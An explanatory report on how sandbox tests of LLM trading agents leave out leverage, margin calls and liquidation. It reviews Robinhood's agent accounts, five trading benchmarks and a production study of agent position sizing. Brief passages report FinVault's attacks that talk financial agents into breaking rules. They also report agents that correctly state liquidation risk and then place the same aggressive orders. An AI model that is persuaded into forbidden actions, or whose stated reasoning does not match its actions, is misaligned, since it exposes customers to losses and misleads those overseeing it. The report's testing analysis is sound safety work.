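# Testing AI financial agents in sandboxes that leave out leverage and ruin

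## How financial agents trade, and how a trading account can fail

A financial agent is an AI system that decides on trades or payments and carries them out through software tools. Most recent ones run on a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which reads and writes text, including the structured commands that place an order. Developers usually test such an agent in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real deployment, before they trust it with much money.

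Many sandboxes give the agent pretend cash and let it spend only that. Real brokers and exchanges also lend money, offer contracts that give the trader a position many times larger than the deposit, and accept promises to pay later. An account that uses these can lose everything in a price move that would reduce a cash account's value by a fifth.

### The agent's loop

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop: the agent takes in market information, stores what has happened so far, reasons about what to do, executes a trade and learns from the outcome. In practice this can be simple, as it is with the tools that the US retail broker Robinhood gives to agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes the instruction to buy 100 dollars of a stock whenever it falls 2 percent in a day. With the tools listed in *Trading with your agent*,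 also from Robinhood, an agent given this instruction would fetch the stock's current price and previous close, then the account's value and buying power. If the stock has fallen far enough, the agent can simulate the order and read any warnings, place the order, and check whether it went through, before waiting and repeating the process.

Buying power in a cash account is the cash, but in an account that can borrow it also includes money the broker is willing to lend. An agent that reads the figure as money it owns could therefore borrow without deciding to. The time between passes through the loop also matters, because prices move and brokers act during it.

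### Four kinds of test

A backtest replays past market data as if the agent had been trading at the time. It holds the price history fixed, so the agent's orders change only its own balance. Developers like backtests because they are inexpensive and repeatable.

Paper trading uses pretend money at live prices. Nobody knows the next price in advance, so the agent cannot cheat by using it. But the market still does not react to the agent's orders, and the software has to assume that an order would have been filled at a price near the one on the screen.

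In a simulated market, the tester writes the exchange and the other traders as software, so the agent's orders can move prices. The exchange's rules and the rules the other traders follow stay fixed. The tester can stage a crash a thousand times, but the crash is only as realistic as the simulated traders' behavior.

In a small real account, the agent places real orders through a broker and can lose real money. The tester fixes the stake and usually the period, and cannot rerun a bad week. Robinhood tested its agent this way with its employees. The *AI Agent Agreement*, which sets the terms for that trial, warns employees that the trial is "not a simulation or paper-trading environment".

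Any kind of test can include leverage or leave it out. A backtest can compute margin and force positions closed, and a real account can be cash-only. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* documents a platform that connects agents to real accounts but caps every order and limits sales to shares the account already holds, so an agent cannot bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. Using real money is therefore not enough to test how an agent behaves under leverage. Only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues counted as tested in a closed loop came with explicit transaction costs. When researchers leave out the easy parts of trading, it isn't safe to assume that they have modelled the harder ones.

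### Leverage, in one account

Suppose an agent's account has 10,000 dollars of equity, which is what would remain after closing every position and paying every debt. The agent borrows 40,000 dollars and buys 50,000 dollars of stock. The position's full market value, including the borrowed part, is called its notional. Leverage is notional divided by equity, which here is five. If the price falls 10 percent, the position loses 5,000 dollars. The agent still owes the lender 40,000 dollars, so the whole loss comes out of its equity, which falls by half. If the agent had instead bought 10,000 dollars of stock with its own cash, it would have lost 1,000 dollars.

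| Price fall | Equity, cash only | Equity, leveraged | Leverage after the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 5,000 | 9 |
| 15% | 8,500 | 2,500 | 17 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 0 | no equity left |
| 30% | 7,000 | −5,000 | in debt |

The last column shows the agent's leverage rising from five to nine and then seventeen as the price falls, even though the agent has not traded since it bought. Each further percent of decline therefore takes a larger share of its remaining equity.

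Lenders act before an account's equity reaches zero. They require an initial margin, the collateral needed to open a position, and a lower maintenance margin, the collateral needed to keep it open. When equity drops too low, a stockbroker may issue a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If the collateral does not arrive, or if the venue skips the call, as crypto exchanges commonly do, the venue closes the position by force, which is called liquidation. If the maintenance margin were 10 percent of notional, a figure chosen only for illustration, the example account would be liquidated after a price fall of about 11 percent, with roughly 4,400 dollars left before fees.

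If the price recovers completely the next day, the cash account is back at 10,000 dollars, but the liquidated account still has about 4,400 because it no longer owns the stock. A test would miss this loss if it used only the starting and ending prices, so it has to follow the price in between.

Perpetual futures give a trader the same exposure without a conventional loan. A futures contract gains or loses with the price of an asset, and the trader posts collateral worth a fraction of the notional. Unlike ordinary futures, perpetual futures have no expiry date, so regular funding payments between buyers and sellers keep their price near the asset's. In the perpetual futures available through Robinhood's crypto wallet, funding is due every hour, and Robinhood warns that in extreme markets it can erode margin and bring liquidation closer. Funding is calculated on the notional, so it can be large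 relative to the collateral. At a hypothetical rate of 0.01 percent an hour, a trader with a 50,000-dollar position would pay 5 dollars an hour, or 3,600 dollars over thirty days. That is more than a third of the example account's equity, lost with no change in price.

Selling options can be worse. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date, and a put gives the right to sell one. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller, who is "short" the option, keeps the premium and owes whatever the option turns out to be worth. Suppose the example account sells calls on 1,000 shares of a 50-dollar stock, again 50,000 dollars of notional, at a set price of 50 dollars, and collects 2,000 dollars. If the stock stays at 50, the agent makes 20 percent on its equity and appears skilled. If a takeover bid lifts the stock to 70 overnight,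 the agent owes 20,000 dollars and the account ends up 8,000 dollars in debt. An agent that already owned the shares could deliver them, so calls sold without owning the shares are called "uncovered".

### How an account ends

Liquidation is the most obvious outcome that simple tests leave out. It can ruin an agent, meaning that the agent loses too much to continue, even when the remaining balance is well above zero. According to Robinhood's *Day trading*, a help page for British customers, an account needs at least 2,000 dollars to borrow on margin. The example account would fall to that level after a 16 percent decline if nobody had closed its position sooner, and a strategy that depends on borrowing would have to stop.

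A trader can lose the whole deposit and still owe money if the price jumps past the liquidation point before anyone can sell, as in the table's last row. Some crypto exchanges cover such shortfalls from a reserve. If the reserve runs out, they force other traders' winning positions to close, a practice called auto-deleveraging, so an agent can lose its position even when the trade is profitable.

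An account can also end because the firm holding it fails. In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers customers, within limits, when a member broker fails and their cash or securities are missing. According to Robinhood's overview of agent accounts, SIPC does not cover cryptocurrency held through Robinhood's crypto company, or its futures business.

Agents can also make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as adding an extra zero to an order or sending a payment to the wrong address. Stopping the agent afterwards may not help. Under the terms of Robinhood's staff trial, agents could run scheduled tasks as often as every minute, and pausing an agent did not cancel or reverse an order that Robinhood had already received.

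Trading costs drain an account slowly through commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, slippage (the difference between an order's expected and actual price), and, for these agents, language model fees. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that Robinhood plans to charge the standard rate for model use after a free period on a cheaper model. If trading costs come to 0.1 percent of the position each day, a cash account with no gains loses about 22 percent in 250 trading days. An agent that maintains a 50,000 dollar position with 10,000 dollars in its account pays 50 dollars a day. That would use up the 10,000 dollars in 200 days, and the position would be liquidated well before then.

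A cash-only account that owns its assets outright cannot face liquidation or owe more than it holds. It can still lose everything through a failed exchange, an irreversible order, or a bet of all its money on one company that goes bankrupt, and costs can gradually use up its money. So a tester with a good reason to leave out leverage still has to deal with most of the failures on this list.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

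Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That figure covers any use of a tool, including a price check, although Roberts describes the uses as transactions. Most of them are probably price checks or similar requests. Finder, a consumer comparison site, gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than 1.6 billion dollars of notional trading volume. That is about 8,000 dollars of trading per customer, presumably since launch, while the September figures imply up to 200 tool uses per account a day.

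The range of assets these agents may trade has grown quickly. At launch they could only buy stocks and sell what they held. By November, according to Finder's reading of Robinhood's newer documentation, they could trade stocks, options and crypto, but they could not trade futures or place multi-leg options orders, which combine several contracts in one trade. Finder does not distinguish between buying and selling options, so it remains unclear whether an agent can sell uncovered options.

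It is unclear whether a customer's agent can borrow on Robinhood today. The terms of the staff trial warn employees who open the agent account as a margin account that they could lose more than they put in, so Robinhood has evidently planned for agent accounts with margin. But those terms are for employees testing a pre-release product. Robinhood's overview and trading guide for agent accounts do not mention margin, and neither does its product page, *Put institutional power to work*.

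On the evening Robinhood introduced agents inside its own app, it also announced leveraged perpetual futures for eligible US customers. 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the contracts cover eight cryptocurrencies, with leverage of up to ten on bitcoin and ether and up to three on the rest. The article also describes borrowing of up to four times for trades within the day. At leverage of ten, a customer with 10,000 dollars of equity can hold 100,000 dollars of bitcoin, and a 10 percent fall in the price wipes out the equity. By its third-quarter call in late October, Robinhood counted agentic trading and perpetual futures among 17 new products, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). However, Finder reported in November that futures were still closed to agents.

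US rules have loosened as well. Until June 2026, customers needed at least 25,000 dollars of equity if their broker classed them as "pattern day traders", based on how many trades they opened and closed within a day. An agent trading on margin every few minutes could have reached that count in a morning. On 4 June, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, replaced the rule with a requirement that equity stay in proportion to the account's exposure during the day. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to switch, according to the US government's investor-education entry *pattern day trader*. At a broker that has switched, an account with 10,000 dollars can make any number of day trades on margin, provided it has enough equity to support its positions.

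Robinhood's main safeguard is to give the agent a separate account. The agent can read the customer's other accounts but can trade only in its own. Robinhood's in-app agents also ask for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that off, but Finder reports that approvals were still rolling out for outside agents. The separate account limits the customer's loss to the deposit only as long as the account cannot borrow or sell uncovered options. If it can, the customer may have to cover losses with money from outside the account. Other brokers already allow agents to do more. For readers who want an agent to trade futures now, Finder suggests Webull, which lets customers connect their own agents to trade them.

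## Stating the safety claim and checking what existing benchmarks can show

An agent might be safe trading listed shares with 10,000 dollars in a cash account but unsafe with the same amount in a margin account. The safety claims for the two accounts need different tests, so a tester has to choose a claim before choosing data or software.

The tester also needs to define "safe" with a number. For the cash account, the tester could claim that an agent with $10,000, no ability to borrow and a list of 20 large US companies will lose no more than $2,000 in three months, except under extreme conditions that the tester names. For the margin account, the tester would also have to claim that the agent keeps its equity above the maintenance margin, never ends up owing money, and cuts its positions when it gets a margin call.

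### Tying a verdict to its test

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a general form for claims like these. The tester states the system, sandbox, scenarios, assumptions, means of intervention and method of measurement. The result is a tested property, such as that the account never fell more than 15 percent below its peak over 82 days of replayed prices. The deployment claim, such as that a customer can trust the agent with savings, is separate, and the test supports it only as far as the assumptions hold.

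The framework has six groups of assumptions. It was developed mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, so the financial examples in this table are additions.

| Assumption | Cash account in listed shares | What a margin account adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity: the sandbox represents what matters | Prices, dividends, trading costs | Maintenance margin, interest, forced sales |
| Coverage: the right conditions ran | Falls lasting weeks or months | Sharp falls within a day |
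| Observability: the records show what happened | Daily account value | Equity and leverage between the agent's decisions |
| Containment: the test itself does limited harm | Losses stop at the deposit | Somebody must pay if the account goes below zero |
| Transfer: the result carries over to deployment | The deployed account cannot borrow either | The deployed broker uses the same margin rules |
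| Governance: someone reviews the evidence | The reviewer knows what the agent may buy | The reviewer knows who can raise the borrowing limit |

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on 15 dimensions, such as timing or how easily someone else can rerun the experiment. The tester picks out the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim, and the claim can earn no more than the lowest grade among them. In symbols, the cap on a claim D is

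L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d in Rel(D),

where e(d) is the grade for a dimension and Rel(D) is the set that the claim cannot do without.

A backtest with complete logs that anyone can rerun deserves two strong grades, but if it includes no liquidation, its grade for the margin claim is still capped at "absent", and more runs would not raise that cap. The same backtest might earn a respectable grade for the cash claim, because liquidation is not in that claim's necessary set.

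The example from Singh and colleagues that is closest to trading involves agents completing tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with imitation websites and software tools. Someone might conclude from high scores there that an agent is safe to use on real accounts. Singh and colleagues grade the support for that conclusion as absent, because the tests include no evidence that permission controls would hold on a real account.

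The rule is a policy for limiting what people conclude. It gives no probability of failure, and the paper reports no experiment showing that systems with high grades fail less often. The rule also depends on testers choosing the necessary set honestly. It forbids dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but a tester who wants a pass can still leave liquidation out, and only a reviewer who understands margin would notice. The rule is probably most useful as a checklist for that reviewer.

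### Five trading benchmarks

Most published tests of trading agents are benchmarks, which are fixed tasks for comparing models. Developers have since released stronger models than any tested in the benchmarks below, so the designs matter more here than the rankings.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) backtested 13 language models on 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in simulated cash and made one round of decisions a day, at the opening price. If a model tried to spend more than it had, the software sent the order back until the model produced one it could afford. Chen and colleagues describe an older backtest, InvestorBench, as limited to one stock at a time and to data from before 2021.

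Sending orders back is reasonable in a cash account, but it discards evidence that would be useful for testing margin accounts. A real margin broker may accept the same order and lend the difference. Chen and colleagues list miscalculated share quantities as one of two common errors in their test, and in a margin account such an error can lead to a loan. Publishing how often each model tried to overspend, and by how much, would take almost no effort.

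Their results also show that an agent's safety depends on leverage. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. It averaged between 11.2 and 14.9 percent for the 13 models, against 15.2 percent for a portfolio that bought all 20 stocks and held them, and the authors conclude that agents can manage downside risk. But the example account with leverage of five faces liquidation after a fall of about 11 percent, and by that standard every model would have lost its positions. The comparison is crude, since an agent that had moved partly into cash would have lasted longer, and an agent able to borrow might have traded differently.

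*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) used paper trading instead. It ran 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025, on 15 US stocks and, separately, on ten markets at Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where contracts pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At each step the agent chooses what fraction of its money to put in each asset, including cash. The fractions cannot be negative and must add up to one.

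Those two conditions rule out debt. The account's value is the sum of each quantity times its price, and no quantity or price can be negative. An agent with leverage of five would need 500 percent of its equity in stocks and minus 400 percent in cash. Allowing that would take only a small change to the code, but the tester would then have to decide what the lender does as prices fall. The published equations also have no term for a failed exchange or currency, so the agents' own cash was always safe, even though they could bet on whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, would become insolvent.

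On stocks, the maximum drawdowns in this test were between 1.8 and 3.5 percent, so every model would have survived at five times leverage. The most likely reason for the contrast with StockBench is that part of StockBench's test window falls in months it classes as a downturn. A tester who used either benchmark to draw conclusions about margin would get opposite answers depending on the dates.

Unlike the others, *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets its agents bet that a price will fall. Its benchmark, Agent Market Arena, tested four agent designs, each with five language models, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies with pretend money at live prices. Each day the agent chooses buy, sell or hold. "Sell" means taking a short position, which in a real account means selling borrowed shares and having to return them. The published formula multiplies the day's price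 change by 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold, then compounds the results.

That is a form of leverage without its consequences. Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars of equity shorts 10,000 dollars of stock, and the price rises 20 percent on each of three days. If the agent left the position alone, it would lose 7,280 dollars and have 2,720 dollars of equity supporting a short position of 17,280 dollars. Its leverage would be more than six, and its broker would probably be demanding collateral. The formula gives 5,120 dollars of equity instead, because it resets the short position every day to match the remaining equity, as if the agent had bought back part of it each evening at no cost. If the price more than doubled in one day, the formula would give a negative balance and keep compounding it. The formula leaves out stock borrowing fees, margin calls and account closure.

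*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) simulates execution more carefully. It replays recorded order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell, from Kalshi, a US prediction market, charges Kalshi's fees, and makes some orders wait in a queue. In the first four episodes, an agent built on a small language model lost 2.8 percent overall, while an agent that traded at random lost 0.1 percent, mainly because it traded much less. At one point in the bitcoin episode, the language model's account was down 36 percent from its peak. However, each episode starts with a fresh 1,000 dollars, so even a large loss in one has no effect on the next.

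The fifth benchmark, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave six models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table compares its design with those of the other four. "Not stated" means that the paper neither describes the feature nor rules it out.

| Benchmark | Borrowing | Short selling | Margin and liquidation | Trading costs | Default by a venue | Can the account end early? | Money |
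| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StockBench | No | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated | Pretend, past prices |
| LiveTradeBench | No | No | None | None | Not stated | Not stated | Pretend, live prices |
| Agent Market Arena | Not stated | Yes, up to the full account | None in the return formula | Results with and without fees | Not stated | No rule in the return formula | Pretend, live prices |
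| Prediction Arena | No | Bets against an event by buying the opposite contract | None | Real fees and spreads | Not stated | Possible, but the limits aim to prevent it | Real for six models, pretend for four |
| PredictionMarketBench | Not stated | Can buy the opposite contract; other short sales not stated | Not stated | Fees and queues | Not stated | Not stated; each episode ends at settlement | Pretend, past order books |

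None of the five papers describes an account that a lender can close or a trading venue that fails, and two leave out trading costs. The missing margin rules are a choice, since Agentic Trader, a foreign-exchange system from the University of Hong Kong, does model leverage and margin.

### What Prediction Arena can support

Prediction Arena uses real money, which readers may take as a guarantee of realism. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the six models $10,000 on Kalshi and let them trade every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. People watched the system but did not override individual trades.

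The software rejected any order that an agent could not pay for in full, fees included. Agents could not borrow, overdraw or move money between accounts. They also could not put more than 15 percent of the account into one market. According to the paper, without this cap a model might "lose everything, and be unable to continue", which would make the benchmark less useful. The cap is sensible for comparing forecasting skill over time, but it means that the test was designed to avoid ruin.

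All six accounts lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. Under the 2,000-dollar limit from the cash claim above, five of the six would fail within two months, one of them by a single dollar. The comparison is loose because the accounts traded event contracts rather than shares. A failure is still informative, because an agent that loses a quarter of its money when it cannot borrow has not shown that it can be trusted with borrowed money. A pass would be much less informative, because the agent would have had no chance to borrow too much or mishandle a margin call.

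The 15 percent cap limits how much an agent can bet on each market, but not how much it can bet across all markets at once. If an agent bets the maximum on one market at a time and loses every bet, it still has about 20 percent of its money after ten losses, because each bet shrinks with the account. But if it holds six positions at the limit, puts its last 10 percent into a seventh, and loses all seven, the account is empty.

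A milder case occurred on 11 February, when the account run by a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell 9 percent in under six hours, from 10,196 to 9,279 dollars, as several related positions settled against it at once. Zhang and colleagues list checks for correlation between positions as a planned improvement. Correlated positions were probably common, since weather bets made up 71 to 97 percent of each model's settled positions.

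The cap also applies to what the agent paid for a position, not its current value. Suppose an agent spends 1,500 of its 10,000 dollars on contracts at 20 cents and the price rises to 60 cents. The position is now worth 4,500 dollars in an account of 13,000. If the event then fails to happen, the account has a drawdown of about 35 percent from that position alone, even though the agent never exceeded the cap.

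The length of the test mattered a great deal. Before the main evaluation, the same Grok model traded real money for 23 days, gaining 10.9 percent with a maximum drawdown of 4.1 percent. In the 57-day test that followed, it lost 20 percent, with a maximum drawdown of 30.9 percent. Anyone who had approved the model after the first run would have underestimated its maximum drawdown by a factor of more than seven. Each model had only one Kalshi account in the main test, so the results can't show how much of the difference between models was luck. The two worst performers after the first 34 days were also the worst at the end, but the order of the other four changed.

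Zhang and colleagues emphasize that from 9 February to 9 March, the six models lost an average of 22.6 percent on Kalshi but only 1.1 percent on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. The average account fell 12 percent, from about 8,620 dollars on 14 February to 7,605 dollars on 9 March. For the loss since 9 February to reach 22.6 percent, the average account would have had to lose another 12 percent between 9 and 14 February, yet the worst single-session loss by any model in the whole test was 9 percent. The Polymarket average includes one model that never traded and another that made only 18 trades. Models may have lost less on Polymarket partly because they risked less, so the contrast is weak evidence that an agent is safer on one platform than the other.

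Trading with real money did test whether the models' orders could be filled, which paper trading does not. Kalshi often rejected their orders because nobody was offering to trade at that price. Four newer models traded with pretend money for three days in March, and the software filled all their orders whether or not a counterparty existed. One lost 10 percent on Polymarket but stayed almost level on Kalshi. The paper rightly warns against comparing this group with the first.

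Prediction Arena supports the fairly narrow claim that six particular models, with these prompts and under these limits, lost a sixth to a third of their money on Kalshi event contracts over eight weeks in early 2026. It also provides some evidence about order rejection and correlated bets. It cannot show whether a model would stay within sensible limits if the software did not enforce them, and it provides no evidence about margin calls, debts or failed exchanges.

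### When a test can leave leverage out

The best argument for leaving leverage out of the sandbox is that the deployed agent will not have it either. If the broker holds the agent's money in a cash account and refuses any order beyond the balance, a margin call cannot happen. A tester who builds a margin engine, the software that computes margin and triggers liquidation, would then spend months modelling an event the customer will never face.

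Singh and colleagues partly support this reasoning. In their framework, an enforced limit changes the claim and can make some dimensions unnecessary, on two conditions. The limit must not depend on the faculties it is supposed to guard, and it needs its own evidence, including a test that it stops what it should. A broker's refusal to lend can meet both conditions, but an instruction in the agent's prompt not to borrow fails the first, because it works only if the agent reads it correctly and obeys.

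Leaving leverage out also reduces the data a test needs and makes its results easier to compare. StockBench needs one price per stock per day, whereas a margin test also needs prices within the day. Margin rules differ among brokers, so a result under one broker's rules may not hold at another. Leverage also makes it harder to separate skill from the size of the bet. Before interest, a 10 percent gain on the agent's own cash could come from a 10 percent return without borrowing or a 2 percent return at five times leverage. When an experiment uses real money, a ban on borrowing also caps the possible loss. Zhang and colleagues could lose at most $60,000 on their six Kalshi accounts and lost about $14,400.

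This is a good argument for benchmarks that rank how well models choose assets. It holds as a safety argument only while the deployed agent has no leverage, which a ban on borrowing does not guarantee.

Options are the clearest problem. In the earlier example, an agent sold calls on a 50-dollar stock for 2 dollars a share. Suppose it instead spends its whole 10,000 dollars buying those calls, which give it the right to buy 5,000 shares, worth 250,000 dollars. It has borrowed nothing, will never get a margin call, and cannot lose more than its deposit. But it loses the whole deposit if the stock is at 50 dollars or below when the options expire. If it had bought ordinary shares with its cash, a small fall in the stock would have barely reduced the value of its account.

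Leveraged funds are easier to overlook because they trade on an exchange like shares. Such a fund does the borrowing itself and might aim to deliver three times an index's return each day. If the index falls 10 percent two days in a row, it loses 19 percent in total and the fund loses 51 percent. If the index falls 10 percent and fully recovers the next day, the fund still ends about 7 percent lower. The phrase "cash in listed shares" could easily include such a fund, so a careful claim has to name the permitted products or explicitly exclude leveraged funds.

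The results from Yu and colleagues suggest how much the product matters. With no borrowing in either test, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking model had a maximum drawdown of 2.3 percent on stocks and 72.1 percent on Polymarket over the same weeks. A Polymarket contract that costs 5 cents and pays a dollar or nothing works much like an option. Across all 21 models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. The Sharpe ratio is average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. Good results on stocks were therefore a poor guide to how a model would do with riskier products.

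Users may also switch margin on after the test. The agent's model, prompt and code may all stay the same while one number in its input changes. An agent that always invests 95 percent of its buying power will hold 9,500 dollars of stock in a cash account with 10,000 dollars. If the user enables margin and the broker reports buying power of 20,000 dollars, the same agent buys 19,000 dollars of stock, and a cash-only test would have given no warning. Robinhood's agents went from buying shares to trading options and crypto within about six months of launch, so the permissions in force on the day of the test may not last.

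The agent should not be able to change them. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attackers can talk financial agents into breaking rules. The benchmark covers 31 business settings, such as lending, insurance and payments, with working databases, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent changes something it should not. It does not measure trading losses, but it bears on whether a ban would hold. It tries eight kinds of attack on each of 107 weaknesses. At least one attack worked on 21 percent of the weaknesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model by this measure, and on 86 percent for Qwen3-Max. If an agent has a tool that can enable margin, or can approve its own request for it, a tester should expect someone to eventually persuade it to do so.

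A tester who leaves leverage out therefore needs to make sure that the limit on leverage holds. The broker, or software that the agent cannot alter, should enforce the limit, and it should cover options, leveraged funds and short sales as well as loans. The tester can check it by submitting three orders that should all fail: one for more than the cash balance, one for a triple-leveraged fund and one to sell shares the account does not own. It is also worth doubling the reported buying power in the sandbox, without building a margin engine, to see whether the agent doubles its positions. If it does, the verdict should lapse as soon as anyone enables margin on the account.

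## Risky behavior that appears when an agent can choose its stake

An agent trading with leverage has to decide how large a position to hold relative to its equity, whether to change that ratio after a loss, and how close to let the price come to liquidation. In a cash account, the rules settle these matters. An agent may decide them badly, and a test with cash only or a fixed stake will not show it.

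A leveraged agent can also add collateral to a losing position. Many crypto exchanges offer isolated margin, which sets aside separate collateral for each position so that a liquidation costs the trader only that collateral. For example, an agent with 10,000 dollars might put 1,000 dollars behind a 5,000-dollar position. Ignoring maintenance margin, a 20 percent fall wipes out the 1,000 dollars but leaves the other 9,000 untouched. If the agent adds another 1,000 dollars before then, the position survives until the price has fallen 40 percent, and liquidation then costs 2,000 dollars. A few more additions can put most of the account behind one losing trade. None of the studies below reports how often agents do this, so a tester has to check for it.

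### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The best evidence on how agents choose leverage comes from a company's study of its own platform. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes agents on DXAP, which DX Research Group built and runs. Users write a strategy in plain text and set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for settings such as risk tolerance and trading frequency. The agents then trade perpetual futures at prices from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. About 100 agents were active at a time in summer 2026, nearly all running Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. Most accounts started with $10,000 in simulated money, and the simulator liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have.

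The main analysis covers 6,400 positions that agents closed between 8 June and 24 July. For each one, Barton and colleagues measured how much the asset's price had varied from hour to hour over the previous day, then used this hourly volatility to sort the positions into six equal groups. The third column below is an added calculation that converts hourly volatility into a typical one-day price move, assuming that hourly moves are independent, and multiplies it by the leverage of five.

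| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Typical one-day move, as a share of collateral | Median leverage | Median notional | Liquidated | Median return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 8% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 12% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 17% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 23% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
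| 5 | 1.22% | 30% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 43% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was five in every volatility group, and the rank correlation between volatility and leverage was nearly zero. At that leverage, a 20 percent price move against the position uses up the collateral. That equals 13 typical daily moves in the calmest group but just over two in the most volatile. Matching the calmest group's risk would have required cutting leverage to about 0.9 in the most volatile group. The agents instead took slightly larger positions in the more volatile assets.

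The liquidation rate jumps between the first and third volatility groups and then stays roughly level. But returns worsen throughout, even when Barton and colleagues exclude every liquidated position. They blame position sizing, because the entries looked about equally good in every group under a standard exit rule.

A cash-only test might have caught the larger positions in volatile assets, but it could not have shown the constant leverage or its source, which seems to be mostly the users. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to leverage, and when a user named a leverage in the strategy text, the agent followed it closely. Differences between agents explained 60 percent of the variation. A test of the model with its default settings could therefore miss the leverage that customers will choose.

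### Who got liquidated

The exchange simulator liquidated 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2 percent), and those positions accounted for 74 percent of the gross loss. The typical trade is therefore a poor indicator of the risk.

The liquidations were also concentrated in one configuration. Agents that followed price momentum and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11 percent of positions but accounted for 128 of the liquidations, or 62 percent. Roughly 18 percent of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4 percent for all other agents. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting closed 411 positions with no liquidations, where the fleet's average rate would have produced about 13.

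A tester looking for dangerous settings would probably start with the risk slider and might never try the frequency slider. But users chose their own settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the frequency slider caused the liquidations. People who want an agent to trade as often as possible may also write more aggressive strategies. The pattern appears across 70 agents and holds when they are compared within the same day, so one reckless user or one bad day can't explain it.

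These counts are of liquidated positions, and most of the liquidations probably did not end an account. DXAP uses isolated margin, which limits the loss to the collateral behind each position. At five times leverage, a $5,000 position requires $1,000 of collateral, a tenth of a new account. By mid-August the median agent's notional was about 10 percent of its equity, though this was more than four times the figure for a matched sample of human traders on Hyperliquid. The first liquidation could have ruined an agent that put its whole account behind each position.

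### Knowing the distance to liquidation

As a possible remedy, Barton and colleagues used a prompt that required agents to work out how far the price could fall before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but the requirement did not change the sizes they chose. When they stated it, 5.8 percent of the positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 percent when they did not.

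Nobody randomly assigned agents to state the distance, so the result doesn't show that the arithmetic is harmful. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state it when they were already planning something aggressive. The result is still a problem for anyone who grades an agent by reading its explanations, because an agent can describe a danger accurately and then place the same order.

Hiding account information from agents seems to lead to larger drawdowns. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiveOption*, tested language models on options trading in a simulator with margin rules. In one experiment, they hid the account's state from three models trading options that expired the same day. Average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4 to 12.4 percent, with increases for all three models, even though they made only about half as many trades. The effect on returns was too noisy to interpret.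 Agents therefore appear to use information about their own accounts, and a sandbox that leaves out equity or existing positions will make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Asking the agent to repeat one of its account figures, as on DXAP, is a much weaker intervention.

Orders that close a position automatically would have helped DXAP's agents more. Barton and colleagues compared the actual results with what the same entries would have earned with a stop that closes the position after a 2 percent move against it and a target that closes it after a 4 percent move in its favor. These orders would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position (uncertainty range 0.21 to 0.57 percent), with about 60 percent of the gain coming from avoiding the 205 liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. The estimate also assumes that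 stops fill without slippage, which is least realistic in a crash, when stops matter most.

Stops can also fail. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions opened without their protective orders because the software had hit a quota. A tester who relies on stops to make an agent safe should include runs in which the stop is never placed.

### Larger stakes after a loss

Barton and colleagues found no sign that recent profits or losses affected position size nearly as much as users' settings did. The main evidence that language models raise their stakes after losing comes from gambling experiments, where researchers can control the odds.

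Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models 100 dollars each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of paying three times the amount bet, so bets lost 10 percent on average and the best policy was not to play. Every bet was 10 dollars in half of the games, while in the other half the model could choose any whole number of dollars from 5 to 100. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The numbers here come from the version of the paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference.

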